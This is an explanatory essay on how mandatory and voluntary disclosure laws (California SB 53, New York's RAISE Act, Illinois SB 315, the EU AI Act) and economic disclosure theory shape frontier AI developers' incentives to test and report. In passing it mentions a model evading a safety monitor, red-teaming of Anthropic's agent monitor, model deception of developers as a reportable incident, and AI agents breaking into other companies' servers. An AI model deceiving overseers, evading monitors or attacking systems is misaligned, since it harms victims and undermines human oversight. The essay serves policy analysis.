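# Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers, and What Each Does to Their Incentives

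## What developers disclose, to whom, and which laws require it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Disclosure means telling people outside the company what a model can do, how the company tested it, where it runs and what has gone wrong with it. Until recently, each developer decided how much of this to reveal. Legal requirements to disclose some of it took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and will take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Developers still choose to publish other information. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure give companies different reasons to test their models, release them and discuss the test results, and people who work on AI policy disagree about which serves the public better.

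Mandatory and voluntary disclosure matter only because developers know things that nobody else can find out. For example, Anthropic's employees used its Claude Mythos Preview model widely in the later stages of its development, before its release, and reported that it made them about four times as productive on average. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites both facts, with Anthropic as the source. When only employees use a model, there are no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to test it, so the public could not have learned either fact without the company's account.

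### Internal and external deployment

External deployment means making a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment means the developer's own use of the model to write code, generate training data, run experiments or evaluate other models, often before a release and sometimes without one. SB 53, California's main statute on the subject, uses "deploy" only for external deployment. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Charnock and colleagues instead classify deployment by task, and count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as maintaining the training infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

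California's duty to publish a report on a new model begins when the developer deploys it. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff, however capable the model is, does not have to publish a report on it but must send a confidential summary to a state office.

"Transparency" also covers three choices that a developer or a legislature can make separately. A disclosure may be voluntary or mandatory. It may go to the public, or in confidence to a government office or an outside evaluator. And it may describe a plan, such as the tests a company intends to run and what it will do if a model fails them, or report a result, such as a test score or an accident. A safety framework, which sets out a developer's rules for dangerous capabilities, is a public plan. The large developers wrote theirs voluntarily before California made them compulsory. The summaries of internal risk assessments that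 those companies now send to California are mandatory but not public. Anthropic voluntarily gave unpublished internal documents to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

### What there is to disclose

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer could give about an internally deployed model into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The same categories also fit models on sale.

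Capability information includes scores on public benchmarks, how far internal models are ahead of the public ones, and the share of the company's computing power used to run internal models. It lets outsiders see a jump in ability before a product is released. But a competitor that learns of a large new training run, or of a shift of computing power to automated AI research, may speed up its own work.

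Usage information covers the tasks that models perform, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Outsiders can use it to estimate how far an internal accident might spread. A developer that discloses it may reveal a proprietary workflow or draw criticism for supervising its models so little.

The argument for disclosing safety mitigations is that outsiders can find flaws in them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But a description detailed enough to help a friendly tester would also help a thief, or a model trying to evade the monitor.

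Governance disclosures cover who may use a model, which uses the company forbids and how staff can report concerns. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. Such details help outsiders judge how mature a company's controls are and whether a few insiders hold too much power over a capable system. But a company that expects to publish its findings may examine its own practices less closely.

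Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence. They base this on documents the companies already publish and on auditing practice elsewhere, and have not tested the arrangement. They concede that confidentiality does not help a developer whose safeguards are weak, since the regulator may still object, and that an outsider can hardly check a report without access to the internal models. To address the lack of access, they point to a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily let METR examine their most capable internal models.

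### California's SB 53

California's approach began with a veto. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom rejected SB 1047, a broader bill on the same models, and then convened a group of experts to propose something else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that group's recommendations. The experts' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), rested its principles on the phrase "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, spell out the reasoning. AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check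 the claims. (Some contributors to the guide have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.)

SB 53 covers any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Act has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

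A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The statute does not set the thresholds itself.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains basic information such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses, and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of third-party involvement. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

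Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than that office. The class of reportable events is narrow. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury;
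- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

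On a plain reading, only the last of these would cover a model that broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars' damage but hurt nobody.

The public sees little of what developers report to the state. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized, aggregated account of incidents each year. The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act.

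Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, up to $1 million per violation, and only against large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no such penalty if it fails to. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue that qualifies a developer as large. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers still have little incentive to mislead, because their reports form a written record that others can hold against them later, but this argument assumes that someone can discover that a report is wrong.

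### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Legislature's statute page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that an amendment to an earlier version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

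Much of the amended text matches California's word for word, but the New York State Legislature kept some differences. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers will pay its costs. A large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state.

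Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that sets the Act apart, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The reporting duties resemble New York's. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and regular summaries of risk from internal use go to the agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, the audits start a year later, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

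The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three statutes look deliberately coordinated, with California providing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. If so, New York and Illinois provided most of the "verify" half of California's slogan. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but allows them to report that no outsiders did.

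### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest model-level duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

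The details are in a Code of Practice, which a developer may sign to show that it complies. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model. Under Measure 7.1, which Charnock and colleagues cite, the report must cover how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build or oversee other models. Signatories must also send the AI Office incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Under Measure 10.2, they need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a European model report is confidential by default, whereas a Californian one is public.

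The scope of the duty to report incidents is unsettled. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces the uncertainty to one definition in the Act, and suggests that the uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

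| Law and maximum penalty | What the developer owes | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53**: $1 million per violation | Safety framework | Public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| | Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Public | Before or at external deployment |
| | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
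| | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| **New York RAISE Act**: $1 million, then $3 million | Safety framework and transparency report | Public | As in California |
| | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts |
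| | Critical safety incident | The same office; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| | Statement of owners and contacts | The same office | Every two years and after material changes |
| **Illinois SB 315**: $1 million, then $3 million | Safety framework | Public | From January 2027 |
| | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Emergency management agency | Regularly |
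| | Critical safety incident | The agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| | Audit of compliance | Independent third party carries it out | Yearly from January 2028 |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice**: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Model report, including internal use | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market |
| | Serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days |

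### Voluntary instruments, and how SB 53 absorbs them

Developers began publishing system cards and safety frameworks voluntarily, before any of these laws applied. The system card, the most familiar of these disclosures, is published with a model and describes its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Governments encouraged both practices without requiring them. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House that they would test models before release and report publicly on their capabilities and limits, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 a larger group promised to publish safety frameworks. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which also had no legal force. OpenAI has also created its own framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions, which it cited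 in its defence when California sued it over a break-in by its agents, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53 attaches legal consequences to this voluntary material. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Developers still write their own frameworks, but the state requires them to have one, cover the ten subjects in it and make it public. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same $1 million penalty as one that hides an incident.

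This makes the law a hybrid, and its strictness varies from company to company. A violation would be hard to prove against a developer that promises to "consider appropriate measures", and easier to prove against one that commits to a precise test and response. Either developer may rewrite its framework at any time, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

System cards may now also combine summaries that the law requires with test results that the company chose to add, because a developer can satisfy the transparency-report duty inside a system card. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, even in documents that the law doesn't require. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A large developer in California can therefore still disclose only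 the minimum, but anything it volunteers about catastrophic risk exposes it to some legal risk.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that a consensus is forming around this model, which requires developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. It cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Whether federal law will override the states

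As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three federal attempts so far: a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws.

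Congress has also considered disclosure rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that combined frontier transparency, incident reporting and independent verification with a three-year limit on state action. The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. One clause would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

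That clause is now changing. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, that the new version would also require disclosures about AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Industry still wants a single standard. At a panel, the head of a technology trade group warned that inconsistent state rules burden small firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Of the three frontier statutes, at least California's and New York's reserve most of their duties for companies with more than $500 million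 in revenue, so that objection applies better to state AI law in general than to the frontier statutes.

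## Theory: when a developer reveals results without being required to

A company that knows its product is good has a reason to prove it. Economists have used this point to study when companies disclose by choice, and some have concluded that laws requiring disclosure are often unnecessary. Most of this work is about consumer goods and share prices, so it applies to frontier AI only to the extent that developers and their customers meet its assumptions.

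### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof took the example of used cars to describe a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each car is worth half as much again to buyers. Every car should then change hands. But at a price of 60, only owners who value their cars at less than 60 will sell. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to buyers, so nobody will pay 60. At any other price, too, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of the price to buyers, so the market collapses.

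Customers' ignorance is unlikely to make AI developers stop selling, but it weakens their incentive to spend money on safety. If customers cannot tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, both sell at the same price, and the careful developer earns nothing from its tests.

### Unravelling

Akerlof's sellers could not prove that their cars were good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, asked what happens when sellers have proof and can choose whether to show it. Both found that nearly all sellers show it, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling.

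Imagine many developers whose models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its model's score and can publish proof of it for free. Customers pay a price equal to the score they expect a model to have.

If nobody publishes, customers expect the average score and pay 50 for every model. A developer with a score of 80 can get 80 by publishing, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 50. Customers then know that a silent developer scored below 50, and they pay 25, the average for that group. Now developers between 25 and 50 do better by publishing. Once they publish, customers pay a silent developer only 12.5, and after six rounds they pay less than 1.

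Customers can reach the same conclusion without going through the rounds. Suppose they would pay some amount s for a silent developer's product. Every developer with a score above s would publish, so the silent developers would have scores between 0 and s, averaging s/2. Customers would therefore pay s/2 for a silent developer's product, and s can equal s/2 only if s is zero.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller claims it contains at least six, a sensible buyer concludes it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism". A customer this skeptical will assume that a model said to "meet or exceed" a safety standard only just meets it.

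Grossman showed that the result does not depend on competition. Even a monopolist that will never deal with its buyers again discloses everything, although it has the most to gain from misleading them. This matters for AI because the developer of the most capable model may have no close rival for a while.

He concluded that if disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing to a law against lying. He also thought a broad duty to disclose could do harm, because a seller who fears being sued for leaving something out may publish so much that buyers cannot find the important facts. But he urged "extreme caution" about his policy conclusion, because it fails when disclosure is costly.

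### What the argument assumes

Full unravelling needs five conditions:

- someone can verify the results that a developer publishes;
- publishing costs the developer nothing;
- customers know that the developer has results;
- customers draw the right conclusion from silence;
- customers care about the quality that the results measure, and agree on which results are better.

### When publishing has a cost

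Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure, which I will call c, to the model.

A developer with score x now earns x − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, it earns T/2, the average score of the developers below the threshold score T. A developer at the threshold earns the same either way, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If c is 10, developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and customers pay 10 for their models. A developer with a score of 15 would keep only 5 after paying to publish, so it stays silent and gets 10. If c is 25, the bottom half of developers stay silent, and if c is 50 or more, all of them do.

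Developers as a group would be better off if none of them published. Customers pay 50 on average either way, but when c is 10, four in five developers spend 10 on publishing. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that the market produces more disclosure than is best for society, and that governments should subsidize sales without disclosure. He warned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their goods. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, adds that the cost to a company may not be a loss to society. If the cost comes from revealing secrets to rivals, other people may benefit from those secrets.

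Such costs can also shrink as secrets go out of date. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu suggests that this could help explain why companies delay some accounting reports. A developer might likewise keep a new training method secret until rivals have caught up, then publish it.

### When customers do not know whether results exist

A developer may be silent because it has nothing to publish. Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) studied companies that sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A company with bad results can then stay silent and appear to have no results.

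Let p be the probability that a developer has results, and x the price that customers pay when it is silent. Developers with results publish if their score is above x. The silent group therefore contains developers without results, whose average score is 50, and developers hiding scores below x, whose average is x/2. The price of silence is the average over both groups, weighted by their size:

x = [50(1 − p) + p(x/100)(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p(x/100)]

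Multiplying out gives px²/200 + (1 − p)x − 50(1 − p) = 0. The table shows the solution for three values of p.

| Probability that a developer has results | Price of silence | Share of developers with results that hide them | Share of silent developers that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

When half of developers have results, customers pay a silent developer 41 because it may have no results to publish. When nine in ten have results, customers are more suspicious of silence and pay only 24, so developers with scores between 24 and 41 also publish.

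A rule that lets outsiders know which tests a developer ran can therefore discourage the developer from hiding results, even if it doesn't require anyone to publish them. California's safety frameworks do some of this, since readers can tell from them that certain results should exist. This matters most for tests and details that the mandatory summaries of catastrophic risk leave out.

The rule works only if the list of tests is complete. Milgrom noted that his result holds only if buyers can verify a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows. In the model, p is also set by chance, but a developer can lower it by choosing not to run a test.

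### When customers misread silence or disagree about quality

Some customers may assume that a silent developer is average. If a fifth of customers always assume this, the rest reason correctly, and the price is the average of what all customers would pay, a silent developer receives a price of about 17. Developers that score below 17 therefore stay silent. Economists have run experiments to measure how often people make this mistake.

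Customers may also disagree about which results are good. *Private disclosure* (de Meza, 1984) found that an honest monopolist with identical customers never withholds socially valuable information if disclosure is free, but may reveal too little if customers rank quality differently. AI customers do differ in this way. A school may want a model that refuses most questions about computer hacking, while a security company needs one that answers them. A high refusal rate would attract the school and put off the security company, so if a developer keeps the rate secret, neither can be sure that the rate is one it would dislike.

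### How well frontier AI fits the model

Developers have no agreed scale of safety like the one from 0 to 100 in the example. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) write in *AI Governance through Markets* that developers use standard benchmarks for capabilities but lack uniform measures of risk, which makes it hard for investors and insurers to compare companies. One catalogue they cite lists more than 700 risks drawn from 43 frameworks.

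With so many possible measures, a developer can choose the ones that make it look best. Milgrom analysed a seller with more results than a buyer has time to absorb, and found that the seller reports only the most favourable ones. A developer that ran 20 tests, and whose customers will read about five, publishes its best five. Sceptical customers should assume that the other 15 results are no better than the worst of those five, but they can make this inference only if they know that the developer ran 20 tests.

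Outsiders may not know what to ask. Grossman accepted that a duty to disclose appears useful here, and gave the example of a house, which can have so many defects that a buyer cannot list them all. People outside an AI company have the same problem with a new model because they may not have imagined its dangerous abilities.

Developers' claims are also hard to verify. Outsiders can repeat some tests once a model is on sale, but they usually cannot test unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and developers keep some test questions secret. Tomei and colleagues cite a study that documented 43 questionable research practices in machine learning that misrepresent a system's abilities without amounting to outright misconduct. They suggest independent audits, which would let someone check a company's claims without making its technology public. If nobody can check, a careless developer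 can make the same claims as a safe one, and customers cannot tell them apart, which is the problem Akerlof described. California's ban on false statements does not solve this problem unless someone can prove that a statement is false.

Grossman proposed warranties for products whose quality nobody can verify. The seller promises to pay if the product fails. A seller of bad goods expects to pay more often, so buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers offer customers unlimited indemnities, which are similar promises. But an indemnity protects only the customer who signed the contract, and no company could pay for the worst accidents that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

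Disclosure usually does a frontier developer some harm too, though how much depends on what it discloses. Publishing a score does little harm, but describing how the developer achieved it may save a rival months of work. Smith's notes distinguish news that discourages competitors, such as a technical lead they cannot copy, from news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they could also sell. Companies gain by announcing the first kind and tend to withhold the second. In some models, a company discloses news only if it is moderately good, because very good news would provoke a damaging response.

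The law can encourage or discourage voluntary disclosure. California discourages it by attaching legal risk to voluntary statements. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that when companies instead risk being sued for withholding bad news, they volunteer less good news, because investors take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. They still thought that stricter law could be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive.

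### Harm to people who are not customers

The assumption that customers care about the quality in question is the one that fits frontier AI worst. Many of the most serious dangers fall on people other than the customers. If a criminal uses a model to make a weapon, or an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. Customers have little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to harm strangers, so a developer gains little by proving that its model is safe for them.

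Suppose that in the cost model the scores measure safety for third parties, and customers pay only a fraction w of each point. A developer then earns wx − c by publishing a score x and wT/2 by staying silent, so developers stay silent below the threshold T = 2c/w. With a cost of 10, developers below 20 stay silent if customers value the safety of others as much as their own (w = 1), and developers below 40 stay silent if customers value it half as much. If customers value it a fifth as much, nobody publishes. If they do not value it at all, even a tiny cost keeps every developer silent.

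In that case customers also can no longer conclude from a developer's silence that its model is dangerous, because a developer with a safe model would have been silent too. Better verification would not solve the problem, since a developer with perfect proof of safety would still earn nothing by showing it.

The case that developers disclose too much is weaker if a published result helps a government or a hospital prepare for a danger, because neither the developer nor its customers take that benefit into account. In the basic example, disclosure only changed how customers' money was divided among developers, so the money spent on it was wasted.

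Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about markets, arguing that developers who reduce risk can attract investment, get better insurance terms and win contracts. Their formula for an investor's valuation of an AI project is E(X) − λσ(X), the expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, where λ measures the investor's dislike of risk. They acknowledge that the expected return is the investor's own and leaves out harm to others unless someone includes it, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

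The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows how harm to others can become a concern for investors. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. Investors pressed the company to disclose its liabilities and risks, but they did so after the disaster and largely because BP had to pay for the damage. Investors in an AI developer have a similar reason to ask about third-party safety if courts are likely to hold the company liable. But their interest is limited to the value of the company, because they cannot lose more than they invested, and the damage could be far greater.

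Some dangers threaten both a developer's customers and other people. An agent that ignores its instructions might delete a customer's files or attack someone else's computer, so a developer can expect customers to pay for evidence that its agents follow instructions. The incentive to reveal results is weakest for dangers that customers do not share, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons.

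### What developers should be expected to publish

Together, these models predict that developers will publish favorable results that customers value and can check, and withhold most others.

| Information | Value to customers | Cost of publishing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on standard capability benchmarks | High | Low | Published freely, with the best results most prominent |
| Reliability and data security in customers' own use | High | Low | Published freely if the results are good |
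| Tests of whether a model helps with weapons or attacks on others | Low | Moderate | Reassuring summaries at most, with few poor results |
| How safeguards work in detail | Low | High | Withheld, or given to evaluators in confidence |
| Abilities and uses of unreleased models | Low | High | Withheld, unless the news attracts investors or staff |
| Accidents that harm outsiders | Negative for sales | High | Withheld, unless the victim is likely to reveal them |

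The exception for accidents follows from the model of uncertain information. If a victim has already announced a break-in, everyone knows there is something to disclose, so the developer's silence looks worse than it would have before.

Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. Frontier developers have similar motives. Four of them took a risk by letting METR examine their most capable internal AI models. Sales alone would not justify that risk, but it could make sense for companies that also want the trust of regulators, employees and investors.

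## Theory: how a duty to disclose changes what developers test for

The unravelling argument assumes that a developer already knows how safe its model is. In practice, it has to run tests to find out, and it can choose not to. A law that requires developers to publish whatever they find makes a bad result more damaging to them, so it can lead them to test less.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

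Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and is worth 100 to customers if it is safe and 40 if it is not. The developer can find out which by running a test that costs k. Outsiders cannot see whether the developer ran the test, but a developer that ran it can prove the result.

If the law requires developers to publish every test result, and they obey, customers know that a silent developer has not tested. They pay it 70, the average of 100 and 40. A developer that tests is paid 100 half the time and 40 the other half, which also averages 70, but the test costs k. Its average earnings are therefore 70 − k, less than it would earn without testing, so no developer tests.

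If publication is voluntary, a developer can hide a failed test. Customers who expect developers to test will assume that a developer that publishes nothing has failed, and will pay it 40. A developer that skips the test has nothing to publish, so it also gets 40. A developer that tests earns 70 − k on average, where k is the cost of the test, so developers test whenever k is below 30.

This depends partly on what customers expect. If they assume that nobody tests, they pay 70 for a silent developer's model. A developer that tests secretly then gets 100 if the model passes and 70 if it fails. That averages 85, which is 15 more than it would get without testing, so testing is worthwhile only if k is below 15. When k is between 15 and 30, developers test if customers expect them to, and otherwise may not.

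*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) described this result as a paradox, in that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this literature, gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. A law that requires developers both to test and to publish avoids the problem, because they can no longer avoid disclosure by not testing.

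### Whether the missing tests matter

In this example, the tests that voluntary disclosure encourages are a waste of money. Customers buy the model whatever the result, so the test changes only the price. Developers pay k for the test so that customers won't mistake them for developers that failed it.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that only reveals something's value earlier from information that lets someone increase that value. He concluded that people have too much incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary, and that sellers should have to disclose it. On his analysis, a mandate's tendency to reduce testing by sellers is an advantage.

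The main reason to test an AI model is that the developer may be able to fix what it finds. Suppose it can repair an unsafe model for 20, but only after a test shows what is wrong. Under mandatory publication, a developer that tests always ends up with a model worth 100, and pays for a repair half the time. It earns 90 − k, where k is the cost of the test, compared with 70 if it does not test, so it tests whenever k is below 20. This is also the best rule for society, because half the time the test leads to a repair that costs 20 and adds 60 in value, which makes the expected gain from testing 20.

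Customers may be wary of a model that once failed. If they pay only 80 for it after the repair, testing is worthwhile only when k is below 10. A law that requires results only for the version on sale would avoid this, but outsiders would not learn how often a developer's early safeguards fail.

A mandate also affects what developers do with bad results. Suppose a repair costs 40. A developer that has to publish a failure can sell the faulty model for 40, or repair it, sell it for 100 and keep 60, so it makes the repair. If publication is voluntary and most silent developers have not tested, customers pay close to 70 for a silent developer's model, so a developer that finds a failure earns more by hiding it and selling the model unrepaired. A mandate can therefore lead to fewer tests but more repairs.

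All of this assumes that customers pay more for a safer model. If a fault endangers only people who aren't customers, fixing it won't raise sales, so sales give the developer no reason to test for it under either rule. Developers do have other reasons for safety work, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reputation, regulation and the possibility that the work makes a product more useful. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, it classed 39% as work on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, and 11% as safety evaluations. It found none on the risks of AI agents interacting with each other. The count leaves out unpublished work, and almost a quarter of the papers were about understanding models' internal workings, which has a less obvious commercial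 use.

### Why some testing survives a mandate

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a fuller model in which firms set their own prices and differ in their testing costs. A firm that knows how risky its product is can choose a better price, so some firms test even when they must publish the result, though fewer than under voluntary disclosure.

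Suppose a developer has 100 potential customers, whose valuations of its model are spread evenly from 0 to 100. An unsafe model does each buyer 60 worth of harm, a safe one does none, and the odds are again equal. Producing the model costs nothing. The developer's best choices are as follows:

| What customers know | Best price | Buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is untested | 35 | 35 | 1,225 |
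| The model passed | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| The model failed | 20 | 20 | 400 |

Under a mandate, a developer that tests makes 2,500 if it passes and 400 if it fails, an average of 1,450. That is 225 more than the 1,225 it makes without testing, so it will pay up to 225 for a test. If it can hide a failure and customers assume that silent developers haven't tested, failing leaves it with 1,225 instead of 400, and it will pay up to about 637. If customers treat silence as failure, it will pay even more, because staying untested is then less profitable.

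Tests are useful to society in this version because people who value the model at less than the harm stop buying it after a failure, and more people buy it after a pass. The next table shows the total benefit (the value customers get minus the harm and the cost of testing) when every developer faces the same testing cost.

| Cost of a test | Mandatory publication | Voluntary publication |
|---|---|---|
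| 200 | 1,975 (developers test) | 1,975 (developers test) |
| 300 | 1,838 (they do not) | 1,875 (developers test) |
| 400 | 1,838 (they do not) | 1,775 (developers test) |

At a cost of 300, the mandate prevents tests that were worth their cost. At 400, it prevents tests that were not.

When testing costs vary between firms, voluntary disclosure has two further drawbacks. Firms with bad results can pass as firms that never tested, so customers buy some products they would have avoided had they known the results. Customers are also too suspicious of firms that have not tested. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but could not find a simple rule for when each is better. They add that a government that could control testing perfectly should also require disclosure, since the only argument against a mandate is its effect on testing.

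### Developers that already suspect a problem

In these theoretical models, a developer that has not run the test knows no more about its product than its customers do. But a real developer has watched its AI model throughout training and often has a good idea of what a test would find.

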